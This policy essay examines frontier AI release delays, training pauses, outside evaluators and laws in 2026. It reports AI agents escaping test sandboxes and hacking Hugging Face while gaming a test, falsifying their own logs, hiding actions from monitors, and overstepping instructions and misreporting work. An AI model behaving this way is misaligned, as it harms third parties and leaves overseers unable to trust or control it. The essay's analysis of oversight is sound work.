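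Most importantly, the developer in the game cannot sell the model to everyone with its attacking skills mostly blocked, as Anthropic did in June. If such safeguards work, defenders can keep their advantage while the public gets most of the model's benefits. The researchers leave safeguards, differences among defenders and competition between developers to future work. Their result is a good reason to give defenders a model first, but it is not a reliable basis for deciding how many weeks they should have it.

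### Damage before release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No customer had asked them to, so a later release date would not have prevented the breach. The game leaves out this kind of harm, because in it an unreleased model does no harm.

OpenAI asked outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, concluded that the models had been trying to score well rather than pursuing a longer-term plan of their own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Astra, the stronger model OpenAI was then preparing, was not involved in the breach (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In late September, Sam Altman still called the breach the most severe event OpenAI had seen.

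The risk of an accident like the breach makes waiting less worthwhile. In the earlier example, the developer lost 1 for each month of study and did best to study the model for three months. Suppose that each month of testing also carries a 1% chance of an accident that would lose it 80. The expected monthly loss then rises to 1.8, more than the 1.7 that the second month was worth, so only the first month is worthwhile. The developer would do better to make its tests safer than to test less.

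According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on staff use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, which left room for such an accident.

### Pauses in training

#### The summer pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its internal research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Other research and work on customer products continued.

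OpenAI used the time to better isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The lasting expense is the computing power for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the computing needed for the model activity being monitored. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) estimate that investigating the breach used another $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. The larger figure equals less than three hours of sales at the revenue OpenAI was reporting in October, about $50 billion a year. Lost research time probably cost more, but OpenAI did not estimate that cost.

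Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents it had reported in late July, including Mythos 5's attack on real people during a UK AISI test. On 14 August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed the training pause about two and a half weeks later.

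The statements do not strictly conflict, since a pause can end once better safeguards are in place. But a rival reading the first would have had little reason to think that Anthropic had stopped anything. The delay in disclosing a pause matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms willing to stop may each keep going until they learn that the other has stopped.

Anthropic built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 of its product engineers had been moving to security work since April, which must have slowed some of its products.

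Some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

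#### The September pause

OpenAI announced another training pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems arose (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026)).

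OpenAI said in October that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet in September. The company contained it, halted training and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. OpenAI also let its staff use the models again that day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

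The one-week pause was clearly worth having because it turned up several unknown flaws. It also showed how much the August work had missed, since a model got out again within weeks of that work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published findings from a review earlier in the year, including a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

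### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because the finished product overstepped users' instructions and misreported its work. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. The second training pause, which was under way at the time, was about a separate problem, models escaping from OpenAI's own systems.

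The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than delaying an entirely new product would have. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, so they lost only the improvement. But the timing was awkward, because Altman was due to speak at the company's annual developer conference the next day. Anthropic released its 5.2 models on 9 November, before OpenAI's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready.

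Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

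The comparison with a car leaves out the model customers were already using, GPT-6 Astra. Holding back GPT-6.1 protected them if it overstepped its instructions more often than Astra, but if it did so less often, the delay left them with the model that overstepped more. OpenAI's statement compared the two models only on persistence, so outsiders could not tell which was true.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so OpenAI needed evidence that the improvement held in other situations. A company hurrying to replace a withheld model has a reason to train for those tests.

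### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. He said it had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, puts the delay at six weeks. Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

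Anthropic plans to use the time to work on classifiers, which guard against misuse by customers, and on controls against unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. Delaying only the release would have given it time to work on the classifiers, but staff would still have been using a model that the company did not yet trust. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones.

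Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier, after telling investors that it needed a steady supply of new models to compete. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic could still sell Fable 5.2.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi agrees that this is sometimes true, but says that at other times the company has not done so or has had no choice. The delay to Mythos Preview was voluntary, but the suspension of Fable 5 was not, so the suspension is not evidence of restraint. In November, outsiders could not see how far the classifiers fell short, so they could not tell how hard the choice had been.

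### The case against holding back

#### Is caution a form of marketing?

*Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the June restrictions, calls them a coup for the AI industry because a product that the government considers too powerful for the public sounds very valuable once the public can buy it. Fable 5's high price and both companies' preparations to sell shares are consistent with this view.

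The claim that developers hold models back for publicity doesn't fit several facts. UK AISI and Mozilla confirmed Mythos Preview's skill for themselves. When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic argued in public that much weaker models could do the same things, which would be poor advertising. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its instructions and reported its work badly, faults few companies would want to advertise. A company can be sincere about a danger and still benefit from the publicity, so its motive is a poor test of whether the danger is real.

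Another concern in the post is that a government able to delay a model could press its developer to change the model's answers about politics. Nothing the companies have published about the June restrictions suggests that this happened, and both restrictions concerned cybersecurity. But Anthropic received its order without a detailed explanation, which makes such pressure harder to rule out.

#### Who loses the benefits?

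A delay also keeps a useful model from people who would do good with it. Outside safety researchers cannot study it, and programmers and scientists go without its help, as do small software makers who are not among the defenders given access. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving a model to selected partners misses most of these benefits, because only wide use shows people what it can do.

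The best reply is a release like Fable 5's, in which the public gets the model and classifiers restrict its dangerous capabilities. Most users lose little, but the classifiers also block honest work that resembles an attack, especially security research. Anthropic had planned to reduce these false alarms after launch, but the classifier it added in June increased them.

#### Power in few hands

While the public waits, the strongest tools are available only to a small group, including the developer's staff, its chosen partners and any officials who decide whom to approve. In June, the US government also barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models for any purpose. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this concentration is itself dangerous, because people with exclusive access to very strong AI could use it to take power.

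This objection concerns the same gap that *The Oracle's Gambit* treats as a benefit. Defenders gain from having something attackers lack, and the critics fear what any privileged group could do with that advantage. For a model whose main danger is software attacks, giving several dozen companies an advantage of a few months seems worth the risk. The same advantage would be much harder to defend for a model that could run a company or a military campaign, because the people with access might themselves be the danger.

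#### Bigger jumps later

*Beware delaying public deployment* mainly warns of a growing gap between the models a company has internally and those available to the public. The post judged that Mythos Preview posed little risk of global catastrophe and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. It grants that a permanent gap might give defenders the largest advantage, but says that keeping the gap would take discipline and cost a great deal, and that a sudden jump at the end could undo the benefit.

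The post also acknowledges that delaying a release may be a first step towards delaying internal use or development. Events since June partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused training, and Anthropic's November delay applies to staff as well as customers. But the pauses were short, and figures that both companies published late in the year showed that each had an unreleased model well ahead of anything on sale.

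Under the post's preferred rule, a company would publicly release each model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for that research. Anthropic's experiment is a small step toward this, but its current timetable would still give the company access before the public. Anthropic would wait two weeks before using a new model to train its successors, while customers would wait at least six weeks to use the model at all.

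## How could outsiders check the facts behind a release decision?

In November 2026, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that its misuse classifiers fell short, although an inspector with full access could probably have confirmed it within days. Other facts behind a release decision are much harder to confirm.

### Which facts can an outsider confirm?

| Fact | What an outsider would need | What would stay in doubt |
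|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Chip counts, electricity use and the company's own records | How much the company got out of it |
| Tests run, and their logs | Every log, stored where nobody can edit it | Tests that the company never recorded |
| Safeguards in place | Freedom to attack the product, and a list of every route to the model | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Effort to draw out abilities | A version that does not refuse, with time and money to test it | Whether a better method exists |
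| What the model will do in use | Records of real use, after release | Rare or hidden harms |
| Whether a company has stopped | Inspectors inside, and records of every chip it uses | Work on chips that it has not declared |

Computing power is the easiest of these to estimate from a distance, because large data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity. Suppose outsiders count 100,000 chips at a site, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The site could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. That is the most the company could have done in that time, and outsiders still wouldn't know whether the chips trained one large model or several small ones, or answered customers' questions.

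Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped training a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic's chips can serve customers in the meantime, so an outsider would need its records of chip use to confirm the delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep racing because they are slow to learn that a company has stopped.

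Test logs are useful evidence if nobody has altered them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records, wrongly believing that a grader would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had in places made it look as if it had run a different command. The falsification METR saw was small in scale, but a company should still store its logs where the tested model can't change them.

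It also matters who chooses which logs an evaluator reads. If agents misbehave in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator who reads 1,300 runs at random has a 27% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If the company chooses the runs, the evaluator can't calculate that chance. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. It got the fuller set only after it pointed out gaps in the earlier data and OpenAI invited its staff back.

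A safeguard that works in a public product can be missing elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An outsider attacking the public product would probably have found the classifiers working. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August risk report.

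An outsider can confirm how many times a developer tried to draw out a dangerous ability and how much computing it used. To judge whether that was enough, the outsider has to make a separate attempt, which can also fail to find the best method. Independent work is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation alone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

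An embedded evaluator can ask for records that a visiting tester might not know about. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* describes Amodei's plan of 12 September 2026, which starts with such evaluators. Altman called them "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would embed them too. Under the plan, leading companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked development, probably with exemptions from US competition law, and governments would cooperate internationally.

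Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had already spent six days inside OpenAI in July and August, investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR took no payment apart from the credits.

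Anthropic offered broader terms in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without permission, though Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can disclose what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. This arrangement is separate from METR's earlier study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which used about 11 weeks of internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

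| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, August–October | Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One incident | Speed of development | Models, incidents and safety practices |
| Evidence | Transcripts and agents' messages | Internal test scores and interviews | Tools much like those of internal risk teams |
| What the company could remove | Anything not already public | Commercially sensitive findings, among others | Narrow categories |

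The exception for architecture could still matter, because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. thezvi argues that companies have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. In November, Johnson reported that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were all embedded at Anthropic with employee-like access. A month earlier, SecureBio had been in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, doing narrow reviews that it needed permission to publish. Either SecureBio had gained more access by November, or being "embedded" involved less access than the word suggests.

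OpenAI took longer to carry out its commitment. On 9 October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and promised details within weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on the developer's staff to know where the relevant information is. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

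According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR "was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told Balesni he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

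The three fired researchers published an open letter on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had also told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The researchers urged OpenAI not to use their dismissals as a reason to drop its plans for outside auditors.

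OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It did not explain the further breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what either side has published. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not describe, and the researchers may not know everything it found. Either way, staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR have reason to tell evaluators less. Written rules on what they may share would help. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. The law does not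 list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### Audits of risk reports

In a risk report, a company makes its own case that its models are safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR (2025) reviewed the report using an unredacted copy, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews with key staff. Such an audit can expose weak reasoning, but it is less likely to find a danger the company has missed, because the company supplies most of the evidence.

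METR sometimes disagrees with Anthropic. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR then updated its review in light of changes it expected Anthropic to make. In October, METR questioned the method behind a later claim about misaligned models but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

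These audits have arrived too late to affect a release. Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, and METR published its reviews of two sections 67 and 83 days later. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 by then, and it released the 5.2 models four days after the second review. An audit that takes more than two months can improve the next report, but it comes too late to inform a decision that a company makes within weeks.

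### Testing by governments

British and American government testers can examine a model before release if its developer cooperates. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring outside tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency or approved private testers would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

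The proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that they would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. In November, Amodei suggested that a federal centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, could decide when a pause was needed.

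Six members of the U.S. House from both parties proposed audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. A separate bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Representative Lieu's office.

Brivael Le Pogam of Argil points out that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim similarly objects to White House officials deciding case by case who may use dangerous capabilities. Amodei partly answers this by limiting the officials' power to the four listed dangers and asking for protections against political favouritism. The test results would also need to be public enough for a court to see whether officials had followed them.

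### Waiting periods

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Suppose a company trains a better model every eight weeks, using the last one to help. It would complete 6.5 models a year. If it stopped work for 14 days after each one, it would complete 5.2, and if it stopped for 60 to 90 days, between 2.5 and 3.1. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the researchers could keep working with the older model.

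An evaluator could check the wait with two dates, when training ended and when the new model first worked on a successor. This is easier than judging whether a company has made a "strong argument" for safety. The exceptions are harder to check. For example, research that makes a model better at following instructions could count as safety work and still help produce a more capable successor. The rule also does not delay public release, so a company could comply while selling the model to the public.

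### What laws and pledges already require

| Rule | Who it covers | What a developer must do or has promised | Can anyone use it to block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents | No, but the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
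| EU rules for general-purpose models, with duties since August 2025 and fines possible since August 2026 | Anyone offering such a model in the EU, with stricter duties generally above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and, under the stricter duties, test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Yes, the European Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Maintain internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee | No |
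| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | No |

The EU rules are the strongest of these. The Commission can examine a model itself and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the provider can release its model without waiting for approval, so an investigation will often come afterwards.

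SB 53 depends more on disclosure. A large developer must describe its risk assessments and how far it used outside evaluators, but it need not use any. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, they may fall below the threshold at which the law requires a report on each new frontier model. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as evidence that a company can submit one document to comply with the law and use another in practice.

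Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

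### Can companies keep their secrets?

An evaluator with full access to a developer's information could leak it or have it stolen. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a thief who broke into METR might learn about four rivals at once. METR monitors its systems for unusual access and has them tested at least once a year. It disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

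Redaction protects secrets but can remove the most useful evidence. thezvi reports that some of the findings that most shaped the conclusions about risk in METR's November study of Anthropic were not made public. METR partly addresses this problem by stating at the top of a report whether the company removed anything important without acknowledging it. In the Hugging Face report, METR stated that OpenAI had not. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but a company can't secretly remove a damaging finding without METR's cooperation.

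This objection is stronger for some facts than for others. A developer reveals little by letting an outsider verify that it ran a test on a certain date or that a safeguard covers every user, but far more by showing its methods for improving models, which rivals could copy.

### Can companies capture or mislead evaluators?

Evaluators that need a company's permission to examine it have a reason to avoid offending that company. METR admits that, while writing the Hugging Face report, it worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders again. This affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR relies on donations, with commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if one company refused it access, but it couldn't examine that company.

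Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't make its inspectors leave.

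A company that chooses its own auditor may be able to try several and publish only a favourable result. If five approved auditors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting a weak safety case, there is a 41% chance that at least one would accept it (1 − 0.9⁵). A regulator could prevent this practice by assigning the auditor or by requiring companies to publish every result.

Companies can also mislead an honest evaluator by narrowing the questions. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had withheld information from METR and Redwood. Even with complete data, METR had so much to read that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse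 their training data. That would let them test a company's explanation instead of only reading its records.

### What about developers elsewhere?

A national law can't reach every developer. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but the Commission would struggle to inspect their data centres. Ordering a company to withdraw an open model wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

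Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as they can without losing the American lead over China, which he puts at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. He therefore wants tighter controls on advanced chips, and better protection against the theft of model weights and the copying of models through their outputs. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it stopped American progress completely and Chinese developers lost no time.

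The objection is weaker within the United States, where a federal law would bind all the leading companies. Anthropic's own rule doesn't slow its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delays. Putting an accredited auditor in every American company would let each one check that the others were following the same rules. The auditors could not check a Chinese developer unless China agreed to let them in, and neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call gives anyone the right to enter.
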